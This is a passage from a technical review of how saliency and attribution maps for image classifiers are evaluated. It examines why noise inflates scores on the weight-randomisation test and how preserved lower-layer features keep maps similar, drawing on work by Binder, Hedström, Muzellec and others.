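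The perturbation-based methods LIME and KernelSHAP also did less well on VGG-16, where their pixel-flipping scores of 12.62 and 12.82 were worse than those of the gradient and Integrated Gradients (11.89). On ViT-B/16 they beat both. Møller and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite pattern, with the perturbation-based method RISE beating Integrated Gradients on VGG16 and losing to it on the transformer. One possible reason is that LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a patch the same score, so their ordering is crude when the measure covers only the first fifth of the removals. Since the results vary across models and experiments, a method's family alone is not a reliable predictor of its faithfulness.

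Comparisons that use both tests are still uncommon, even though Sarpong and Commey's checklist of what papers should report includes a randomisation check and a faithfulness measure. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. They measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computing time, but did not run a randomisation test. They found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, and that one common measure, faithfulness correlation, barely separated the methods. An evaluator who works with transformers should therefore rerun both tests instead of borrowing a ranking from ResNet-50.

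## Checking whether noise earns the good randomisation score

Binder and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason the two tests rank methods differently. Two noisy maps rarely look alike, so a method with noisy maps should do well on the randomisation test even if randomising the model's weights changes little else in the maps. Noise also scrambles the order of the pixels, which should lower the method's faithfulness score.

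### Why SSIM rewards noise

For a patch $A$ of the original map and the same patch $B$ of the map after randomisation, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_B^2 + \mu_A^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score in a patch, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive if pixels that score above average in one patch tend to do so in the other. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominators away from zero.

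Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and variances and a covariance of at least zero, the absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is exactly zero. The first fraction doesn't contain $\sigma_{AB}$, so the covariance can't affect it. The second fraction grows with $\sigma_{AB}$, so its lowest value is at $\sigma_{AB} = 0$. And since $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ is never more than $\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$, the first fraction is at most 1 in size. The minimum is therefore no higher than

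$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

For example, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1. If both patches have a variance of 0.05, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009. Two patches with equal means and a correlation of 0.5 would score 0.50.

Independent random numbers have zero covariance on average, so a map from a random number generator would score almost perfectly. Single patches will show some correlation by chance, but this mostly cancels over a whole image. Dividing the maps by a constant doesn't change this, because the same argument applies to the rescaled maps. Negative covariances make little difference either. In the example, a covariance of −0.00045 gives a score of exactly zero, so noise no longer gets the best possible score, but it is still within 0.01 of it.

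Two clean maps that highlight unrelated parts of an image have a covariance near zero, just as noisy maps do, so a low SSIM doesn't prove that a map is noisy. Binder and colleagues warn that anyone who tunes an attribution method to do well on the randomisation test may end up choosing the settings that give the most noise.

### Rank correlation and squared error

Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve the problem. Spearman's correlation is the covariance of the two maps' ranks divided by the product of the ranks' standard deviations. If that covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible correlation is 0, which is the average for unrelated random maps.

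Binder and colleagues also state in their supplement that the ranks have a non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do. This isn't true in general. The scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6) have a positive covariance because of the last pixel, but their rank correlation is −0.14. The result for Spearman's correlation still holds if one assumes directly that the ranks have a non-negative covariance.

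The supplement also considers the mean squared difference between two maps, each scaled by its second moment. Expanding the square gives

$$E\left[\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt{E[A^2]}}-\frac{B}{\sqrt{E[B^2]}}\right)^2\right] = 2 - \frac{2(\sigma_{AB}+\mu_A\mu_B)}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}}$$

A larger difference is better because it means that the map changed more. If the covariance is non-negative, the difference is again best at $\sigma_{AB}=0$, and its value is 2 if the means are also near zero. Binder and colleagues found that the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, which they call conspicuous because very noisy maps would produce this value.

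However, signed maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input would have an expected squared difference of exactly 2 even without noise. Reversing the new top-layer weights reverses the whole map, by the symmetry argument in the section on the randomisation test, so the product of $A$ and $B$ averages zero over random draws. SSIM is less vulnerable to this because reversing the signs in $B$ flips both $\mu_A\mu_B$ and $\sigma_{AB}$, and the two flips cancel wherever the constants are small. The low SSIM of these methods is therefore better evidence than their squared error that their maps are noisy or have really changed.

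### Why gradients look like noise

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the derivative of a ReLU network varies with its input. They built networks that take one number and return one number, with random weights and 200 ReLUs in each layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

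The derivative of such a network is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every ReLU along it is on. The weight products of different random paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that, for a typical pair of inputs, half the ReLUs in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. At each layer, half of the ReLUs that are on for one input are also on for the other, so over $L$ layers the correlation is

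$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, greatly slow the decline. In a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation, the predicted correlation is 0.7 or 0.1, depending on the weight on each layer's own output.

Binder and colleagues cite this work to explain why gradient maps have low SSIM, but it doesn't fully establish the point. The theorem compares derivatives at different inputs, whereas SSIM compares neighbouring pixels of one image in two networks. Also, the analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, so the analysis describes the randomised copy better than the trained classifier. ResNet-50, on which Binder and colleagues found the ranking gap, has skip connections,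 which should reduce the shattering too.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) examined noise within individual maps using a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves from coarse to fine. Gradient-based maps contained more fine-grained variation than perturbation-based ones. Much of this variation came from max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the whole signal goes to the pixel that had the largest value, so the map becomes speckled after several such layers. For example, a signal of 4 arriving at a 2 × 2 window becomes 4, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average pooling would pass on 1, 1, 1 and 1.

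In ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the fine-grained variation jumped at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. Untrained networks had much the same profile as trained ones, so the speckle comes from the architecture rather than training. This noise doesn't always help on the randomisation test, because speckle that falls on the same grid in both maps makes them more alike, as with the checkerboard patterns that Padmanabhan and colleagues found in Faster R-CNN.

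Calling the variation noise is also partly a judgement. The speckle is part of the exact derivative, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether such fluctuations encode real features of the model. Muzellec and colleagues tested this by using the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Removing the gradient's high frequencies barely increased the prediction error, while shuffling the gradient or replacing it with zeros increased it much more. This supports treating the high frequencies as noise, but the result depends on which image changes are tested. If the change in brightness varies smoothly across the image, only the smooth part of the gradient affects the prediction, so the fine detail would seem useless even if it encoded real features.

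### How noise affects faithfulness

Suppose a method ignores the three-pixel classifier from the first section and gives each pixel a random score. Its maps before and after randomisation have an average rank correlation of 0, so it does better on the randomisation test than the absolute gradient × input map, which has a correlation of 1. But removing pixels in random order gives average outputs of 9.5, 6.33, 3.17 and 0, for a deletion score of 4.75, which is worse than the 4.375 for gradient × input because lower is better.

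Most real maps mix pattern and noise. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation contain the same pattern, with variance $v$, plus independent noise with variance $n$ in each. Their correlation is $v/(v+n)$. If the pattern correctly shows what the trained classifier relies on, the correlation between the map before randomisation and the correct map is $\sqrt{v/(v+n)}$.

| Noise variance relative to pattern | Correlation before and after randomisation | Correlation with the correct map |
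|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Adding noise steadily improves the method's randomisation score while making its map less accurate.

FORGrad, the repair that Muzellec and colleagues propose, is a way to test the effect on faithfulness. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes all frequencies above a cut-off, transforms the result back and passes it to the attribution method. The cut-off is the one that gives the best faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images, chosen separately for each network and method. Muzellec and colleagues then measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 other images. The results for ResNet-50 include:

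| Method | Original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Guided Backpropagation's lead over the gradient in faithfulness fell from 0.13 to 0.07 when both were filtered. On this network and measure, high-frequency noise therefore accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two methods. Smoothness alone doesn't produce a good score, since randomly placed smooth blobs scored −0.018, slightly worse than the same pixels scattered at random (0.041).

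The improvement was smaller or absent elsewhere. On a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, the gradient's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Møller and colleagues later reported gains of 0.014 for the gradient and 0.011 for Grad-SHAP, although these figures have the same labelling problem as the Integrated Gradients result in the previous section.

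The gains also came mainly from insertion. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced missing pixels with uniform noise, filtering raised the gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion scores got worse for five of the seven filtered methods and improved for only one. They found strong evidence that filtering affects insertion (a Bayes factor of 11.33, meaning that the data are about 11 times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none) but very little for deletion (1.79). One possible reason is that removing scattered pixels may corrupt the image enough to lower the classifier's output quickly, while restoring them doesn't make the object recognisable again.

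Binder and colleagues' occlusion test is a deletion-type test that ranks whole patches by average score. For signed maps, averaging over a patch of 15 × 15 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifteenth of its size. Pixel-level noise should therefore have affected the results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients much less than in a test that ranks single pixels. FORGrad is good evidence that noise lowers insertion scores on convolutional networks, but this effect doesn't explain much of the poor faithfulness that Binder and colleagues found.

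### Averaging the noise away

If the gradient scores well on the randomisation test because its maps are noisy, removing the noise should make the score worse. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 after filtering the maps with FORGrad, and judged the results by eye. Each method passed or failed as it had before filtering. This is evidence against noise as the whole explanation, although pass/fail judgements can't show whether the filtered maps changed less under randomisation than the unfiltered ones.

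Hedström and colleagues measured the size of the change. They call the randomisation test MPRT, for "model parameter randomisation test", and their variant, Smooth MPRT, borrows the idea behind SmoothGrad. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise to the image $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and compares the averages:

$$q_l = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x+g_i),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{M}_l(x+g_i)\right)$$

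The notation is the same as for the ordinary test, with SSIM as the similarity measure $\rho$. They treat the case $N=1$ as the ordinary test. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

They compared seven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, randomising the layers from the bottom up. With 50 copies, SSIM rose strongly for the gradient's magnitude and SmoothGrad, but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions. One would expect this if noise had been helping the gradient-based methods.

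But the methods' SSIM scores stayed far apart. The largest difference between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 (11%) on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 (8%) on ResNet-18.

Independent noise on top of a shared pattern would have produced a much larger reduction. In the last row of the noise table, noise with nine times the variance of the pattern gives a correlation of 0.10. Averaging 50 copies with independent noise would divide the noise variance by 50, raising the correlation to 0.85. If a gradient-based method's maps differed only because of such noise, averaging would have raised their correlation nearly to that of Guided Backpropagation.

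### How much of the gap is noise?

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that noise explains about a tenth of the difference between methods on the randomisation test. There are several reasons not to take them at face value:

- Averaging leaves some noise behind. FORGrad improved SmoothGrad more than any other method on ResNet-50, even though SmoothGrad had already averaged its gradients over noisy copies. A tenth may therefore be an underestimate.
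- Averaging also changes what the map explains. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the signed average of gradients over noisy inputs is an estimate of the exact gradient of a different model, one whose output has been smoothed. This isn't true of averaged magnitudes. If the gradients of both networks are largest near edges, averaging their magnitudes can create a shared outline that neither original map contained, and the SSIM will rise for a reason other than less noise.
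- The largest difference depends on only two methods at one stage of randomisation, and the two methods may not be the same before and after smoothing.
- Binder and colleagues found the ranking gap with top-down randomisation. The bottom-up order makes the differences between methods smaller to begin with.
- Hedström and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness in this experiment, so the reduction is a share of the spread in randomisation scores and not of the disagreement between the two tests.

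Other experiments suggest that the effect is real but modest. *Playing the Network Backward* reported a higher rank correlation for SmoothGrad than for the gradient after full randomisation on all three networks, but the differences were only 0.07, 0.09 and 0.01. *FedXCrop* (2026) found higher similarity on a classifier of crop diseases. With the classifier layer and the last feature block randomised, SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation then fell to 0.32 at the next stage. That check used only 40 images and did not include the plain gradient, so it can't show how much of the 0.81 is due to averaging.

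A map without noise can still change completely when the network's weights change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a version of LRP for networks rewritten as the difference of two convex functions. After randomising the last three layers of VGG-16, it found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps. Something other than a lack of noise must have kept these maps almost identical.

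### Measuring a map's own noise

An evaluator can estimate the effect of noise on a method by checking how much its maps vary when the weights stay the same. Muzellec and colleagues measure the distance between the maps of an image and a slightly noisy copy. On ResNet-50, the distance was 0.67 for the gradient and 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, but 0.28 for Guided Backpropagation. Gradient maps therefore change a lot even when the network is unchanged, which limits how similar they can be to the originals after randomisation.

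Spearman's correction for attenuation, a standard formula in statistics, adjusts a correlation for this limit:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{before, after}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{trained}}\; r_{\text{random}}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{trained}}$ is the correlation between maps of two noisy copies of the same image on the trained network, and $r_{\text{random}}$ is the same for the randomised network. Suppose a gradient-based method's maps from before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.10, and its $r_{\text{trained}}$ and $r_{\text{random}}$ are both 0.20. For a second method, the correlation between maps from before and after randomisation is 0.45, and $r_{\text{trained}}$ and $r_{\text{random}}$ are both 0.90. The first method looks far more sensitive to the weights before correction, but the corrected correlation is 0.50 for both methods.

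The correction assumes that the noise in the two copies is independent, and it becomes unreliable when the repeat correlations are close to zero. It also needs a suitable amount of image noise, since too much would change the features the classifier uses. But it can distinguish a method whose maps respond specifically to the weights from one whose maps respond to any change, and it needs only one extra map per network.

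Correcting for noise isn't always appropriate. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of an attribution method, so removing it first may misrepresent how the method performs in use. For example, a radiologist who looks at a single gradient map sees the noise too. The correction makes sense for finding the cause of a ranking gap, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a method is usable should also test the uncorrected maps that people will see.

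### Measuring disorder instead of similarity

Hedström and colleagues' other variant, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It assumes that a fully randomised network should produce a more disordered map than a trained one, and measures the relative rise in disorder:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{M}) - \xi(M)}{\xi(M)}, \qquad \xi(M) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

The evaluator sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins by size, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. The sum $\xi$ is the entropy of this histogram, which is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. Hedström and colleagues use 100 bins. With four bins, for example, a trained network's map with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly across the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is 0.47.

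A purely random map has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so $q$ is close to zero and noise no longer scores highly.

However, Efficient MPRT has a serious weakness because its histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved every high score from the dog to the wall behind it, the map would be completely different, but $q$ would be zero. A map could also rank its pixels in the same order as before and still get a high $q$ if the sizes of the scores became more evenly spread. Another problem is that entropy with 100 bins can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6. If a map's entropy starts near that limit, it can't rise much, so the test may penalise some methods for the same noise that SSIM rewards.

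Hedström and colleagues ranked ten attribution methods and a random map with both the original test and Efficient MPRT, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on handwritten digits. The two tests' rankings differed considerably, and no method was best throughout. Efficient MPRT placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the usual result of the randomisation test and agrees with Binder and colleagues' faithfulness ranking for Guided Backpropagation and the gradient. The random map consistently ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad came below it by small margins.

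Guided Backpropagation's higher rank under Efficient MPRT suggests but doesn't prove that removing the reward for noise closes the ranking gap. Efficient MPRT changes both what is measured and how sensitive the score is to noise, and either change could have raised the rank.

### Are the new versions more reliable?

Hedström and colleagues also tested the reliability of all three versions with MetaQuantus, a toolkit that checks whether a measure stays steady under small disturbances and responds to large ones. It scores each version from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They ran it on four combinations of dataset and network, each with four sets of attribution methods. The table gives our averages of the published scores.

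| Images | Original | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits and clothing | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.668 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.623 | 0.635 | 0.625 |

Efficient MPRT had the best score in nine of the 16 cases, Smooth MPRT in seven, and the original test in none. Most of the improvement was on the small images, where Efficient MPRT had a clear lead. On ImageNet, the averages are within 0.012 of each other, while the standard deviations of the individual scores are mostly around 0.04 or 0.05. There is therefore little evidence that either version is more reliable than the original for photographs, and Smooth MPRT needs 50 times as many maps.

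## Checking how much the randomised model really changed

Binder and colleagues explain the ranking gap partly by noise and partly by how much of the original model survives randomisation. In the top-down test, the lower layers keep their trained weights until late, so the partly randomised network still computes much of what the original did. An accurate map should therefore stay partly the same too, and an evaluator who treats every further drop in similarity as an improvement will penalise accurate methods.

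### Pixels that don't affect the lower layers

Suppose an evaluator has randomised every layer above a certain point. The logit is then

$$S_c(x) = g_c\big(\varphi(x)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the lower layers, which still have their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers, which are now random. If changing a pixel has no effect on $\varphi(x)$, it can't affect the logit, whatever weights $g$ contains. An accurate map gives that pixel a score of zero on both networks.

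A modest number of such pixels can raise the similarity a lot. If 30% of the pixels score zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the formula for shared zeros from the section on the randomisation test gives an absolute rank correlation of 0.65. A noisier method that wrongly gave those pixels random scores would get a correlation near 0 and so do better on the test.

To look for this effect, Binder and colleagues kept a pretrained VGG-16 network intact up to layer 12 and randomised every layer above it. They made LRP maps for three photographs, labelled tench (a fish), golf ball and church, with five sets of random weights. Much of the structure in the maps survived. The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the flagstick and the golf ball stood out before and after randomisation, while the lake, the grass and bare skin scored low both times. When they used LRP to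 explain the sum of the activations at layer 12, ignoring the upper layers, the lake and the grass already scored low.

These examples cover only three photographs and one attribution method, without similarity scores, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. The argument also applies to the gradient, because a pixel that has no effect on $\varphi(x)$ has a zero derivative on both networks. Such pixels limit how far any accurate map can change, but they don't explain why LRP maps stay more similar than gradient maps.

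In practice, most pixels have a small but nonzero effect, which a random upper layer could amplify. Binder and colleagues need a further argument, about strong activations, to show that this amplification is unlikely.

### Skip connections

If the evaluator randomises one block of a network with skip connections, and the layers above that block are roughly linear near the image, the logit splits into two parts:

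$$S_c(x) \approx A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

$A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta_R$, while $B$ passes through the skip connection and doesn't. If an attribution method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, the method's map must contain the explanation of $B$ both before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 by randomising one convolutional layer at a time, in each of the network's four stages. They plotted all 1,000 class logits before and after randomisation for the same three photographs and found them clearly correlated, although they don't give coefficients. When they randomised a layer in the last block, the LRP maps barely changed. They used LRP to separate the relevance passing through the skip connection from the relevance passing through the random weights. The skip connection's share was larger and stayed almost constant,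 while the other share changed a lot.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) provides independent evidence that single blocks often matter little. It reset individual layers of trained networks without retraining them. Returning one residual block (a block with a skip connection) to its weights from before training raised ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet from 34.7% to 38.5%, and ResNet-152's from 31.7% to 32.4%. These averages exclude the first block of each stage, whose skip connection has its own weights. When this reset did little harm, giving the block completely new random weights also did little harm. In ResNet-18, however, many blocks that were robust to resetting on the small CIFAR-10 images were sensitive to it on ImageNet.

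A top-down test, by contrast, randomises many layers together. Zhang and colleagues found that layers that are robust individually are generally not robust jointly. On CIFAR-10, the deeper networks failed when nearly all the residual blocks were reset at once, although resetting a carefully chosen set of about half the layers did much less damage.

More importantly, a top-down test starts with the final linear layer, which no skip connection bypasses, so no part of the logit stays constant from the first stage onwards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the final layer was also the one that could not be given random weights without badly harming performance. When Hedström and colleagues randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the top down, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was random.

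Binder and colleagues also randomised the final layer first in the experiment that produced the ranking gap. The skip-connection argument is therefore a good defence of a method that does badly when the evaluator randomises one block at a time, but it doesn't explain this gap. Trained features still reach the random final layer, though, and some are much stronger than others.

### Strong activations keep dominating

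Consider one neuron in the lowest random layer. It receives activations from $\varphi$, multiplies them by random weights and adds them up. Take a set of $n_L$ large activations and a set of $n_S$ small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. Let $C_L$ and $C_S$ be the two sets' total contributions to the sum. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues bounds the probability that the small activations overtake the large ones:

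$$P(C_S \ge C_L \mid C_L > 0) \;\le\; \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}$$

The paper states the theorem without the condition, as the probability that $0 < C_L \le C_S$. But $C_L$ is positive only half the time, so that probability is half as large. The proof uses the conditional version, and it goes as follows:

1. $C_L$ and $C_S$ are sums of independent normal variables, so they are normal too, with mean zero. Their variances are proportional to the sums of the squared activations in each set.
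2. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak at zero and very heavy tails. Its scale is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The condition $C_L > 0$ doesn't change this distribution, because $C_S$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.
3. The small set overtakes the large one when the ratio $C_S/C_L$ is at least 1.
4. If $m$ is the smallest of the large activations, no small activation exceeds $m/K$. The scale is therefore at most $\gamma/K$. A larger scale puts more probability in the tail, so using this maximum gives the upper bound.

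For example, suppose the top 5% of activations are at least 10 times as large as any in the bottom 50%. The bottom group has ten times as many members as the top group, so $\gamma = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. With $K = 10$, the bound is $0.5 - \arctan(3.16)/\pi$, or about 0.10.

This figure should be compared with 0.25. Two equally strong sets would give 0.25 rather than 0.5, because $C_S$ has to be positive as well as larger. An absolute map ignores the signs of the contributions, which doubles both figures. The small activations then have the larger total up to about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for equally strong sets. So the large activations usually dominate, but there are plenty of exceptions.

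Comparing average contributions makes dominance stronger, and these averages correspond better to how bright two regions look in a heatmap. The fraction inside $\gamma$ is then inverted, and the bound in the same example falls to 0.01.

### Estimates from trained networks

Binder and colleagues calculated the bound for three trained networks using activations from 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 5%, 10% and 15% of a layer's activations with the bottom 10% to 50%. In the earliest plotted layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the highest bounds were around 0.2. In the later layers they were about 0.05 or less, and in some almost zero, because so many activations there are zero or close to it that $K$ becomes very large.

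EfficientNet-B0 fits the argument less well. Its bounds reached roughly 0.3 in some early and middle layers, above the 0.25 for two equally strong sets, so they don't show that the large activations dominate there. The bounds fell below 0.1 only in the last layers.

A top-down test randomises the late layers first, so the argument is strongest early in the test and weakens as randomisation reaches earlier layers. The estimates are also rough, because Binder and colleagues pooled the activations across the whole image, whereas a neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small window of it. A strong activation on the fish and a weak one on the lake may never feed the same neuron.

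### From activations to pixels

Theorem 2 is about contributions to a neuron, but an attribution map contains scores. To connect the two, Binder and colleagues prove that if two inputs both contribute positively to a neuron, the one that contributes more gets an absolute score at least as large as the other's. The proof covers gradient × input, β-rule LRP and Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. It assumes that the two inputs feed no other neuron.

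The plain gradient lacks this property. If two activations are 10 and 1 and their new weights are 0.2 and 0.5, they contribute 2 and 0.5, but their gradients are just the weights, 0.2 and 0.5. There is therefore less reason to expect gradient maps to stay the same under randomisation, even without noise.

Gradient × input has the property, but its maps changed far more than LRP's in Binder and colleagues' own experiment, so strong activations can't fully explain the difference between the two methods. Noise may explain some of it. Another possible reason is that LRP with β = 0 discards negative contributions, so positive and negative scores can't cancel as LRP propagates them back to the pixels.

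The prediction for one neuron has also not been proved for a whole network, where each activation feeds many neurons and the scores pass through several random layers. Binder and colleagues rely on the VGG-16 maps to show that it holds there. If the attribution method assigns scores to inner layers, an evaluator can check the prediction on any network by recording the scores at the output of $\varphi$ and seeing whether the strongest activations still have the largest absolute scores after randomisation.

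### Where the evidence is and which class it supports

Preserved activations can justify a map that keeps highlighting the same places, but not one that is the same for every class. The output of $\varphi$ doesn't depend on which class the evaluator chooses, and only the upper layers determine which class a feature supports.

Suppose an image produces two activations, 10 for a fin and 1 for a flagstick. The logit for "tench" weights them by 1 and 0, and the logit for "golf ball" by −1 and 5. The contributions are (10, 0) for tench and (−10, 5) for golf ball. The fin has the largest absolute score both times, but it raises the tench logit and lowers the golf ball logit. A method that returned (10, 1) for both classes would look very stable under randomisation but give the wrong scores for golf ball.

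Randomisation has a similar effect, since a new weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. A strong activation still gets a large score, but the score changes sign about half the time. This is why Binder and colleagues consider absolute scores especially misleading in a top-down test. They also note that in a ReLU network without positive biases, the scores for a positive logit have a positive total at every layer if the method passes on the whole logit. This holds however random the weights are. It can keep maps alike only when the logit is positive in both the original and randomised networks, and a random final layer often makes it negative.

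The VGG-16 experiment can't distinguish preserved evidence from a method that ignores the class, because it explained only the true class of each photograph. The layer 12 maps confirm that $\varphi$ controls much of the structure, but a map of the trained network may contain little information about the class if it looks much like a map made without the upper layers.

Some maps keep their structure for a reason unrelated to trained features. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) studied Guided Backpropagation, LRP and two related methods, and found that their maps resemble the input image more closely on networks with random weights than on the pretrained network. Researchers have also proved that some modified backpropagation methods largely ignore the upper layers.

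A simple control is to compute attribution maps of the same image for two unrelated classes on the trained network. If these maps are nearly identical, preserved activations do not excuse a high similarity after randomisation.

### Recording the change in output

Whether a map should have changed depends on how much the model changed, so an evaluator should measure both. At each stage of randomisation, the evaluator can correlate all the class logits with the original ones. The trained network's logits for two unrelated photographs may also be somewhat correlated, and that correlation is a better reference point than zero. If randomising one block leaves a logit correlation of 0.95 and a map similarity of 0.90, the high map similarity is not evidence against the method. If the logit correlation has fallen to the reference point and the map similarity is still 0.90, the evaluator should run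 the two-class control.

*Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) checked how much the model had changed by tracking its softmax score, alongside the similarity of the maps, while gradually perturbing its weights. With $C$ classes, the expected result was for the score to fall to $1/C$ and the similarity to about zero, and every method tested passed. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, proposing a general measure of faithfulness based on how well explanations align with the model.

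However, comparing the outputs for one image isn't enough to show how much the model changed. If a classifier changes from $S = x_1$ to $S = x_2$ and both pixels equal 3, the output is 3 both times, but an accurate map has to move from one pixel to the other. To detect such changes, the evaluator can cover patches of the image one at a time, record how much the logit drops in each network, and correlate the two sets of drops. The correlation estimates how similar accurate maps of the two networks should be.

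In the three-pixel classifier from the first section, setting each pixel to zero lowers the output by (4, 3, 2.5) before randomisation and by (8, −1.5, 1) after. The order of the absolute drops is the same, so their rank correlation is 1. Gradient × input also had an absolute correlation of 1, which accurately described the change in the model even though it looked like a failure. The gradient's correlation of −0.5 exaggerated the change.

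This reference depends on the replacement rule, as a deletion score does. If the evaluator darkens each pixel by 1 instead, the drops equal the weights, their correlation is −0.5, and the gradient is the accurate method.

### Randomising the lower layers too

Bottom-up randomisation destroys the trained features first, so the maps have less to preserve. Hedström and colleagues compared it with top-down randomisation on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after one layer in both orders, but SSIM was lower for all the attribution methods with bottom-up randomisation. It noticeably changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP with only positive contributions, which had hardly seemed to respond to top-down randomisation.

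This supports Binder and colleagues' claim that the trained lower layers keep maps similar. It also shows that accuracy is too coarse a measure of how much a model has changed, since accuracy was equally bad in both orders but the maps behaved differently.

But the ranking of the methods shifted only slightly. If preserved features were the main reason Guided Backpropagation and LRP rank below the gradient, removing those features first should have rearranged the order. Hedström and colleagues suspect that noise still affects the bottom-up results and call for more experiments before people rely on that order.

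Full randomisation removes everything the network has learned, so any similarity that remains must have another source. *Playing the Network Backward* found some remaining similarity in ε-LRP maps on VGG-16. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran the same kind of check on its mask-based method, SEAMS, using 100 ImageNet images. The masks from the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, and the overlap between their highlighted areas was only 4% of the combined area.

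The image and the architecture can both produce this remaining similarity. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) found that convolutional networks with random weights can locate objects in photographs. It conjectures that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in those areas as the network gets deeper. A map that highlights the object for a random network may therefore describe that network correctly.

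To find out how much similarity to expect from these sources, the evaluator can randomise the whole network twice and compare the two random networks' maps. If each random network's map is as similar to the trained network's map as it is to the other random one, training has changed the map no more than a new draw of random weights would.

### Excluding the preserved part

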